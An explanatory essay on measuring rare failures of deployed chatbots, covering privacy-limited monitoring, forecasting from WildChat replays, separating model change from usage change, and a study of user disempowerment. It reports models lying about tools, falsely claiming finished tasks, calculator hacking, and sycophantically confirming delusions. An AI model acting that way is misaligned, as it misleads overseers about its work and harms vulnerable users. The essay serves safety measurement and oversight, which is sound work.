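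Between the two weakest private settings, the number of descriptions fell by only 11%, from about 3,700 to 3,300, while the share of topics recovered fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering drops certain types of conversation altogether, though they couldn't tell which. At the strictest setting, only about 300 clusters remained. The researchers attribute much of the loss to their clustering algorithm, so a better one might lose less.

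An analyst reading the surviving descriptions could find them clear and sensible without knowing that most topics were missing. A language model rated Urania's description of a conversation better than the non-private one in 62 to 70% of comparisons, though both kinds scored poorly, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, and people often have many. Someone who discussed the same illness in 30 chats would get a much weaker guarantee than someone who mentioned it once. Liu and colleagues leave a guarantee that covers all of a user's conversations to future work.

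### Public chats as a substitute

Outsiders usually see only the final failure rates. OpenAI can't give its users' conversations to independent researchers, so those researchers can't regrade the replies or look for failures that OpenAI's graders missed. Williams and colleagues therefore tested whether public conversations could replace private ones in a deployment simulation.

Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users agreed to have their anonymised chats published. Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They then compared the failure rates in these replies with those in OpenAI's production traffic.

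On average, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two to three years old, but not accurate enough to confirm a developer's claim that a failure rate had fallen by half.

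Sheahan and Carroll, in a blog post on the same experiment, report higher average errors for misaligned behaviour than the paper does. The post gives 3.6 when graders could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when they could not, compared with 2.5 and 3.1 in the paper. They explain that the post covers more models, adding o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three. If the figures are plain averages over models and use the same categories, the errors for those two older models must have averaged about 5.3 when graders could read the reasoning. An outside auditor who applied the method to another model could therefore do noticeably worse than the paper's average suggests.

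The post also reports that 95% of its forecasts, across five models and 19 categories, were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. With errors that large, if the forecast is 20 failures per million, the live rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 220 per million.

Forecasts from WildChat were least accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6, because the six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours in the post. If every error is a factor of at least 1, as in the paper, the average across all eight would be at least 28. The two figures must come from different calculations, and a few enormous errors may account for the 37.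 But a separate statistical measure also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six categories, so the weakness seems real.

The weakness is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Tamkin and colleagues found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which was not a leading use of Claude.ai. Old chats can still reveal some new failures. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in production.

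Sample size is another limit. If a failure never appears in 100,000 replies, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 30 per million on its rate. A sample of that size that perfectly matched live traffic would contain about four cases of GPT-5.4's unsafe help with self-harm, which occurs at a rate of 37 per million. Using all of WildChat would lower the bound to 3 per million, which is still too high for the rarest failures.

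Comparing WildChat with production traffic also can't show whether WildChat represents the traffic that OpenAI left out. WildChat and OpenAI's sample could agree closely because both lack the same conversations. People who agree to publish their chats probably avoid sensitive subjects, and OpenAI's sample excludes users who refuse to share their data or choose temporary chats.

Public chats let outsiders compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in synthetic conversations, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

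Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They suggest that both methods may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about rare and severe failures. They also had no live rates from other developers to check the results against.

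### Letting outsiders study private traffic

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave outside researchers results from its private data by letting three research institutions design and run their own studies through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) names them as a Stanford laboratory that studies language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, each group had a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, and METR studied Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

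This is progress, because the outsiders chose the questions. But they received aggregate findings instead of conversations, so they couldn't check whether Claude had labelled a given conversation correctly. The samples were also too small to reliably catch very rare failures. A one-in-a-million event has only a 22% chance of occurring even once in 250,000 conversations, and even if it did, Clio's thresholds would hide it.

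Wider access also brings privacy risks. Anthropic ran an additional privacy audit of the data it shared and reported that its protections had worked. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) doubt that the audit is conclusive, because they extracted medical details from synthetic chats in a local copy of Clio.

An outside auditor could learn more about rare failures by working inside the developer's secure system. The auditor could choose a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies, read them there, and publish only the grader's error rates. Nobody would have to release any conversations, but a few more people would read them.

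### How much a developer should look

The argument for looking more closely is that the people a developer fails to protect are often its own users. If a chatbot encourages one person in a million to stop taking a vital medicine, a system that hides small groups will hide that person. Closer inspection can help, as when the safety version of Clio, which drops the minimum cluster sizes, uncovered coordinated abuse.

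One argument for privacy rules is that people tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and failing marriages, often because they don't want another person to know. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like Clio could be misused in ways that harm privacy or civil liberties, and that its existence may make users trust AI assistants less. Government access to the data came up as a concern when they consulted civil-society experts. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, which removes one way of targeting a community. Anthropic says that its employees have no access to raw conversations in the research version.

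Reviewing flags for rare failures is unusually intrusive, because most of the flags are false. With the grader described earlier, reviewers would read more than a hundred harmless private exchanges for every dangerous reply they confirmed. Checking only a sample of the flags would expose fewer people but leave most of the dangerous replies unread.

Whether privacy rules hide too much depends on what the developer does with the result. Estimating a rate requires only a sample and a count, so strong privacy rules interfere little. Helping a particular user requires identifying that user, which aggregate data doesn't allow. A sensible compromise would be to let automated graders read widely, publish only counts, and let staff open a conversation only when the possible harm is severe. Users would still lose some privacy, because a machine would read their conversations and the company would have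 to store them.

Heavier monitoring can also distort the measurements it is meant to improve. If people who talk about suicide learn that staff may read their messages, some will switch to temporary chats or to another company's product. The developer's measured rate of dangerous replies would fall, even though the same people might be getting equally bad advice in conversations the developer doesn't measure.

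## Separating change in the model from change in its use

A live rate can mislead even when no conversations are hidden. A chatbot that becomes popular for personal advice may give more bad advice overall, even if its advice has improved.

That rise would still be tail drift, which can come from the users as well as the model. A change in the live rate is good evidence of drift if it is too large to be chance and the developer used the same grader on the same part of the traffic. To find out whether the model caused the change, the developer also has to know what people were using it for.

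### Shares and rates

Suppose that coding makes up 80% of a chatbot's conversations and personal advice makes up the other 20%. Failures per million conversations are 1 for coding and 40 for advice. If s is the share of each kind of conversation and r is its failure rate, the overall rate is

R = Σ s × r = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 40 = 8.8 per million.

A year later, more people ask for advice and the model gives it more safely:

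| | Share before | Rate before | Share after | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80% | 1 | 65% | 1 |
| Personal advice | 20% | 40 | 35% | 30 |
| Overall | 100% | 8.8 | 100% | 11.15 |

The overall rate rose by 27%, although the model did no worse at coding and did better at advice. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

To split the change into its parts, the developer can change one thing at a time. With the new shares and the old rates, the overall rate would be 14.65, a rise of 5.85. With the old shares and the new rates, it would be 6.8, a fall of 2.0. These two effects add up to a rise of 3.85, but the actual rise was 2.35. The remaining −1.5 is an interaction: the extra 15% of conversations that are now about advice also have the lower failure rate, and 0.15 × (30 − 40) = −1.5. In general, with Δ for a change,

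ΔR = Σ Δs × r + Σ s × Δr + Σ Δs × Δr.

The first sum is the effect of changed use, the second is the effect of changed failure rates, and the third is the interaction. Analysts often divide the interaction equally between the other two. In this example, changed use would then add 5.1 and the lower failure rates would subtract 2.75.

The 11.15 figure determines how many people receive a bad reply, so a developer that reported only the 6.8 figure would hide a growing problem. The 6.8 figure is the better guide to whether the new model is safer.

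Even so, 6.8 doesn't prove that the model improved, because the mix of conversations within a category can change too. Suppose that 10% of the advice conversations involved a crisis and failed 220 times per million, while the rest failed 20 times per million. The average is 40. If crises fell to 5% of advice conversations and the model stayed exactly the same, the average would be

0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 220 = 30.

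That accounts for all of the apparent improvement. A developer can divide advice into smaller categories, but can never be sure that the remaining differences within them don't matter.

### Live rates for four GPT-5 models

The production rates that Williams and colleagues measured changed a great deal between successive GPT-5 models. The table lists three of these rates next to the same models' failure rates on Challenging Prompts, the set of difficult real prompts for which OpenAI publishes results in its system cards.

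| Category and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, live per 100,000 turns | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Extremism, Challenging Prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hate, live per 100,000 turns | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Hate, Challenging Prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Sexual content involving minors, live per 100,000 turns | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
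| Sexual content involving minors, Challenging Prompts | 0.9% | 8.7% | 0.9% | 3.4% |

No model produced extremism on the test, although the latest model had the highest rate in live use. For hate, the test correctly predicted whether each model would be better or worse than the one before, but it got the direction of change over the whole period wrong. GPT-5.4 failed about half as often as GPT-5 on the test but 3.4 times as often in live use.

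The largest relative change is in extremism, which Williams and colleagues report rose 17.9-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. They list about 200,000 conversations for each of the first three models and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. In 200,000 turns, a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 is four cases. A rate of 0.1 would be a fifth of a case, which is impossible, so the published rates must use more turns or some form of weighting. Because the researchers give rates instead of counts, any interval calculated from those rates is only illustrative.

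The next table gives 95% intervals for the live rates, calculated by assuming one graded turn per listed conversation and rounding each count to the nearest whole case.

| Live rate per 100,000 turns | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0 to 1.8 | 0.5 to 5.1 | 0.1 to 3.6 | 3.1 to 6.5 |
| Hate | 7.3 to 17 | 30 to 48 | 13 to 25 | 35 to 44 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.8 to 5.8 | 5.7 to 15 | 3.8 to 12 | 9.8 to 15 |

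On these assumptions, GPT-5 had no cases of extremism and GPT-5.1 had four. If the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Even if larger samples showed that the rise was real, its size would still be very uncertain. For example, one case in a million turns followed by 20 in the next million would be consistent with anything from a 3-fold to an 830-fold rise. The figure of 17.9 is therefore far too precise.

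The change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 is more convincing, because the intervals for extremism don't overlap. The first rise in hate, between about 2-fold and 5-fold, is also too large to be chance. These intervals would be wider if a few users produced many of the cases.

### What changed in the case of hate

The live rates don't show whether the models or the conversations changed, because the four models were sampled one after another, at different times of year, with no overlap. GPT-5's sampling period runs from August to early November 2025, GPT-5.1's to early December, GPT-5.2's to the end of January 2026, and GPT-5.4's covers two weeks in March.

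The replays that Williams and colleagues used for forecasting can help roughly separate change in the model from change in its use. They published replay rates in pairs. The first rate in each pair appears to come from a model replaying its own conversations, and the second from its successor replaying the same ones. If so, the pairs for hate form a chain in which each step changes only the model or only the conversations.

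| Model writing the replies | Conversations replayed | Hate per 100,000 turns | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5's | 12.2 | |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5's | 20.2 | Model |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1's | 37.9 | Conversations |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1's | 27.6 | Model |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's | 14.3 | Conversations |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2's | 25.1 | Model |

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the change in model multiplied the failure rate by about 1.7, and the change in conversations multiplied it by about 1.9. Someone who looked only at the live rates would have attributed the whole increase to GPT-5.1. At the next release the rate fell, and most of that fall also came from a change in the conversations.

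Over the whole chain, the two changes in conversations nearly cancel out, while the three model changes together roughly double the rate. This suggests that GPT-5.4 is more likely than GPT-5 to produce hateful content in the same situation.

The evidence isn't strong. If each replay used about 200,000 replies, each row contains only 24 to 76 cases. The replayed conversations also include the model's own earlier replies. If GPT-5.1 went along with hateful jokes at the start of a conversation, its users may have asked for worse ones later, and that would appear in the chain as a change in conversations even though the model contributed to it.

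### Variation within one release

Live rates also change while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared the weekly rates within each release with the changes from one release to the next. They left out GPT-5.4, whose data covered too short a period, and any week with less than half the usual amount of data.

The median variation within a release was greater than the median variation between adjacent releases. For a typical category, then, a change between releases is weak evidence about the model, because the rate may change as much from week to week within the same release. For the largest changes, above the 75th percentile, the variation between releases was greater.

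Williams and colleagues warn that changes OpenAI made to the product during a release, such as changes to the system prompt, confound the comparison. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. A new one can abruptly change a model's behaviour without retraining, so some of the variation within a release may come from the product and not from its users.

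Chance probably explains some of it too. If OpenAI's 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over the 14 weeks of that sample, there would be about 14,000 a week. A failure that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns would then appear once or twice a week, and the weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero even if nothing had changed. Calculating one rate for a whole release removes much of this random variation.

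Weekly rates can help a developer work out why the failure rate changed. If the rate jumps in the week of a release and stays high, the new model is a likely cause. If the rate had already been rising for two months before the release, the model probably isn't the main cause. This works best when the developer changes one thing at a time and keeps a record of every new system prompt and safeguard.

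### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Sharma and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when they tried to measure a trend at Anthropic. They studied disempowerment, which they define as a person coming to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Chat logs rarely show a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation could cause one of these distortions.

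The researchers first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to screen a week's sample of 1.5 million conversations. It removed those with almost no potential for disempowerment, such as debugging code or looking up facts. It also removed conversations in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers didn't want to count a refusal to help such a user as disempowerment. They told the model to keep a conversation when in doubt. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample, for the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 to grade from "none" to "severe".

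Anthropic summarises the severe cases as follows:

| Potential distortion | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments | A user relies only on Claude's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user leaves many decisions in life to Claude | About 1 in 6,000 |

To see what the screener missed, Sharma and colleagues graded 5,000 conversations in full. The screener had wrongly excluded about 12% of those with moderate or severe signs of any kind. If it also missed 12% of the severe reality distortion in the main study, the true rate would be about 1 in 1,160 instead of 1 in 1,300. But users had chosen to rate the 5,000 test conversations, and the screener excluded 78% of them, compared with 93% of the main sample, so it may have missed a different share of the cases in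 ordinary traffic.

The grader is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error, which is small because 1 in 1,300 corresponds to more than 1,100 conversations. The grader, Opus 4.5, gave the same severity as a human in 74% of 350 test ratings and was within one level in 96%. Disagreements between "moderate" and "severe" matter a lot because severe cases are much rarer.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. If the share of conversations on relationships and lifestyle rose by three percentage points and the share on software development fell by the same amount, the overall rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points without any change in Claude.

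Multiplying each group's share by its rate and adding the results gives the overall rate only if each conversation belongs to exactly one group. In Anthropic's chart, one conversation can belong to several subjects, so the five largest subjects add up to about 135% of the total. Doing this calculation exactly would require regrouping the conversations first.

The conversations also involved several Claude models. During the week of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of conversations, Haiku 4.5 about 22%, Opus 4.5 about 13%, and older models the rest. If these models fail at different rates, the overall failure rate could change simply because users switched between them.

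### Why feedback data can't settle the cause

One week of conversations can't show a trend, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues therefore used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps for longer. They graded 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 from each month except the last.

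The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. With so many conversations a month, the rise is probably not due to chance.

A change in subjects explains only part of the rise. In the rated conversations, software development became less common and the subjects with the most disempowerment became more common. But the rates within those subjects rose as well. For mental health and psychology, the months with the largest shares also had the highest rates, with a correlation of 0.92. (Any two quantities that both rise steadily will be highly correlated, so this doesn't show that one caused the other.)

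The rise within subjects does not necessarily mean that Claude got worse. The sharp increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but Sharma and colleagues point out that the rates rose gradually over several months instead of jumping at the release. Anthropic also says that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has declined from one generation of Claude to the next. Sycophancy was the main way Claude reinforced distorted beliefs, so this is some evidence that the models did not cause the rise.

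The researchers tracked four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it and treating it as an authority. Vulnerability rose the most, but the grader could judge it only from what users chose to reveal. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal problems, or people with such problems may have started to rate more conversations.

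The basic difficulty is that users decide which conversations enter the data. Let θ be the true rate of a problem, a the chance that a user rates a conversation with the problem, and b the chance that a user rates any other conversation. The rate among rated conversations is

θa / (θa + (1 − θ)b).

Suppose 1% of conversations contain a failure, and users are equally likely to rate conversations with and without one. Failures then make up 1% of rated conversations. If users become half as likely to rate ordinary conversations, but no less likely to rate failures, that share rises to almost 2%, although the true rate hasn't changed. The true rate can't be recovered from feedback alone, because the ratings don't show how likely users were to rate each kind of conversation.

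One version of this explanation is that better models gave users fewer basic errors to complain about, so other conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. The published ratings allow a rough check. The thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If fewer complaints caused the whole rise, about 96 of every 1,000 ratings would have disappeared, and the share of any other kind of conversation would have grown by about 11%. That is probably too little to explain a sharp increase. But if different satisfied users began giving ratings, the effect could have been much larger without changing these percentages.

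Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the rise to any single cause, which seems right. To answer this question in future, a developer could ask for permission to keep a small random sample of conversations from every month and run one fixed grader on all of them. That would remove the effect of who gives feedback, but the developer would still have to separate changes in the model from changes in use.

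### Reweighting to fixed shares

The simplest way to separate the two kinds of change is to measure the failure rate for each kind of conversation, then average the rates, giving each kind the same weight every time. In the first example, this gives 6.8 per million instead of 11.15. Epidemiologists do the same when they adjust death rates for age, so that a country doesn't appear less healthy just because its people are older.

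The developer should group conversations by the user's first message. Otherwise, the model can affect each group's share of conversations. If a new model drew people who had asked about recipes into long discussions of their marriages, a developer who grouped by the whole conversation would count more conversations as personal advice and mistake the model's effect for a change in use.

Reweighting becomes unreliable when a risky use is rare. Suppose a kind of conversation made up 0.1% of traffic last year but only 0.01% now, and the model fails in 1% of these conversations. With last year's mix of uses, these failures should add 10 per million to the overall failure rate. A sample of one million current conversations contains only about 100 of this kind, so the developer expects to see one failure, and reweighting counts each failure as ten. The developer has a 37% chance of seeing none,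 which makes the estimate 10 per million too low, and an 18% chance of seeing two, which makes it 10 per million too high.

Larger groups would reduce this noise but hide more changes within each group. However the groups are chosen, the method gives no weight to failures in a completely new use, such as managing bank accounts, because its old share is zero.

The choice of shares can also determine whether the overall rate rises or falls. Suppose the failure rate rises from 1 to 4 per million for coding and falls from 40 to 35 for advice. If coding makes up 80% of conversations and advice the rest, the overall rate rises from 8.8 to 10.2. With equal shares, it falls from 20.5 to 19.5. Neither choice is wrong, so a developer should publish the rate for each kind of conversation as well as the total.

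### Replaying one fixed set of conversations

A developer can have every new version reply to the same set of conversation prefixes, which removes the need to divide conversations into kinds. Any difference in the failure rate then comes from the model or the software around it, from chance, or from measurement errors that affect some versions more than others.

Whether a replay should include the product's safeguards depends on what the developer wants to test. When OpenAI replayed the public WildChat conversations, it included all the safeguards used in its products, so the results describe the deployed system instead of the model alone. That is the right choice for predicting what users will see. To learn whether retraining made the model itself worse, the developer would also have to replay the conversations without the safeguards or with the same safeguards each time.

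A fixed set of conversations becomes less representative as people's habits change. Also, if engineers repeatedly look at the failures in the set and train the model to avoid them, the model may improve much more on those conversations than on others. The developer could keep the set secret from the people who train the model, but it would still contain no examples of newer uses.

One compromise is to use fresh conversations for each release and have both the old and new versions reply to them, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying the ratios from successive releases gives the total change, as in the chain of hate rates. Statisticians use a similar method to track consumer prices when the goods people buy keep changing. But the errors build up, so if each ratio has an independent standard error of 20%, the product of four has a standard error of about 40%. The result can also depend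 on which conversations the developer uses for each comparison.

### Running two versions at once

The best evidence comes from running two versions of the model at the same time and randomly assigning users to them. Both groups then have a similar mix of people, see the same news and use the product in the same weeks. Unlike a replay, this comparison includes what happens later in a conversation.

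The developer must assign model versions at random. In Anthropic's study, different Claude models were available in the same week, but users could choose between them, and someone who picks a more capable model may also bring it harder problems. The developer should also assign each user to one version, instead of assigning each conversation separately, so that a person's experience with one version doesn't affect how they use the other.

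A cautious release provides little information about rare failures because few users receive the new version. The invented chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in 20 of every million conversations. If 1% of its users received a new version, that version would have 100,000 conversations a week, with about two cases of dangerous advice at the old rate. Detecting a doubling takes enough conversations to produce about 25 cases at the old rate, so the comparison would last around three months. If half of the users received the new version, the comparison would take less than two days, but half of the users would be exposed to the new version if it were worse.

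A developer also can't use random assignment to learn why the rate rose during a year when only one version was in service. To find out, the developer would have to keep a small group of users on the old version throughout, which would deny them any improvements in safety.

### Adaptation and slow change

Failures can become more common as people learn what a model will do. Suppose someone discovers a trick that gets past a model's safeguards half the time. At first, people use it in one conversation in a million, which causes 0.5 failures per million conversations. Then the trick spreads online, people use it in 100 conversations per million, and the failure rate rises to 50 per million. The model's response to the trick hasn't changed, so the split into shares and rates would attribute the whole rise to use. Replaying conversations from before the trick spread would not detect the rise.

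The developer still has a weakness to fix. It was in the model from the start, and correcting it could remove nearly all of the new failures. If abusers then found another trick, the share of traffic using the first one would fall because of the repair. In such cases, changes in the model cause changes in use, and no calculation can completely separate the two.

Ordinary users also adapt. Someone who gets good advice about a job application may return with a question about a divorce. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may grow more comfortable confiding in Claude as they gain experience with it. Making a model safer could therefore lead people to have riskier conversations with it.

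Some harm also develops too slowly for a single-turn replay to measure. Sharma and colleagues examined groups of conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, and in most groups that potential escalated as the conversation went on. In one group, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance.

A small change in each reply can have a large effect over such a conversation. Suppose a delusion becomes firmly established only if the model agrees with it five times in a row. If the chance of agreement is 50% each time, this happens in 3.1% of cases. At 60%, it happens in 7.8%. A single-turn replay would show agreement rising by a fifth, while the outcome that matters had become two and a half times as common. (This assumes that each reply is independent. In reality, a model that has agreed once may be more likely to agree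 again.)

Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were predicting failure rates for single replies. Their result is weak evidence about harm that takes fifty replies to develop.

Memory makes the problem worse, because when a chatbot stores facts about its users for later chats, a false belief from one conversation can shape the next. A replay that keeps only the text of the current conversation would leave out this influence. Sharma and colleagues graded each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user from one to the next. Anthropic acknowledges that, for a similar reason, its safeguards may miss patterns that develop over time.

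To detect this kind of drift, a developer would have to assign users to different versions at random, follow them for months and measure the share of users affected. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials and research that covers several conversations per user. The developer would have to link everything each person told the chatbot over that time, so it should ask for explicit consent. People who agreed might differ from those who refused, so the results might not apply to the users most at risk.
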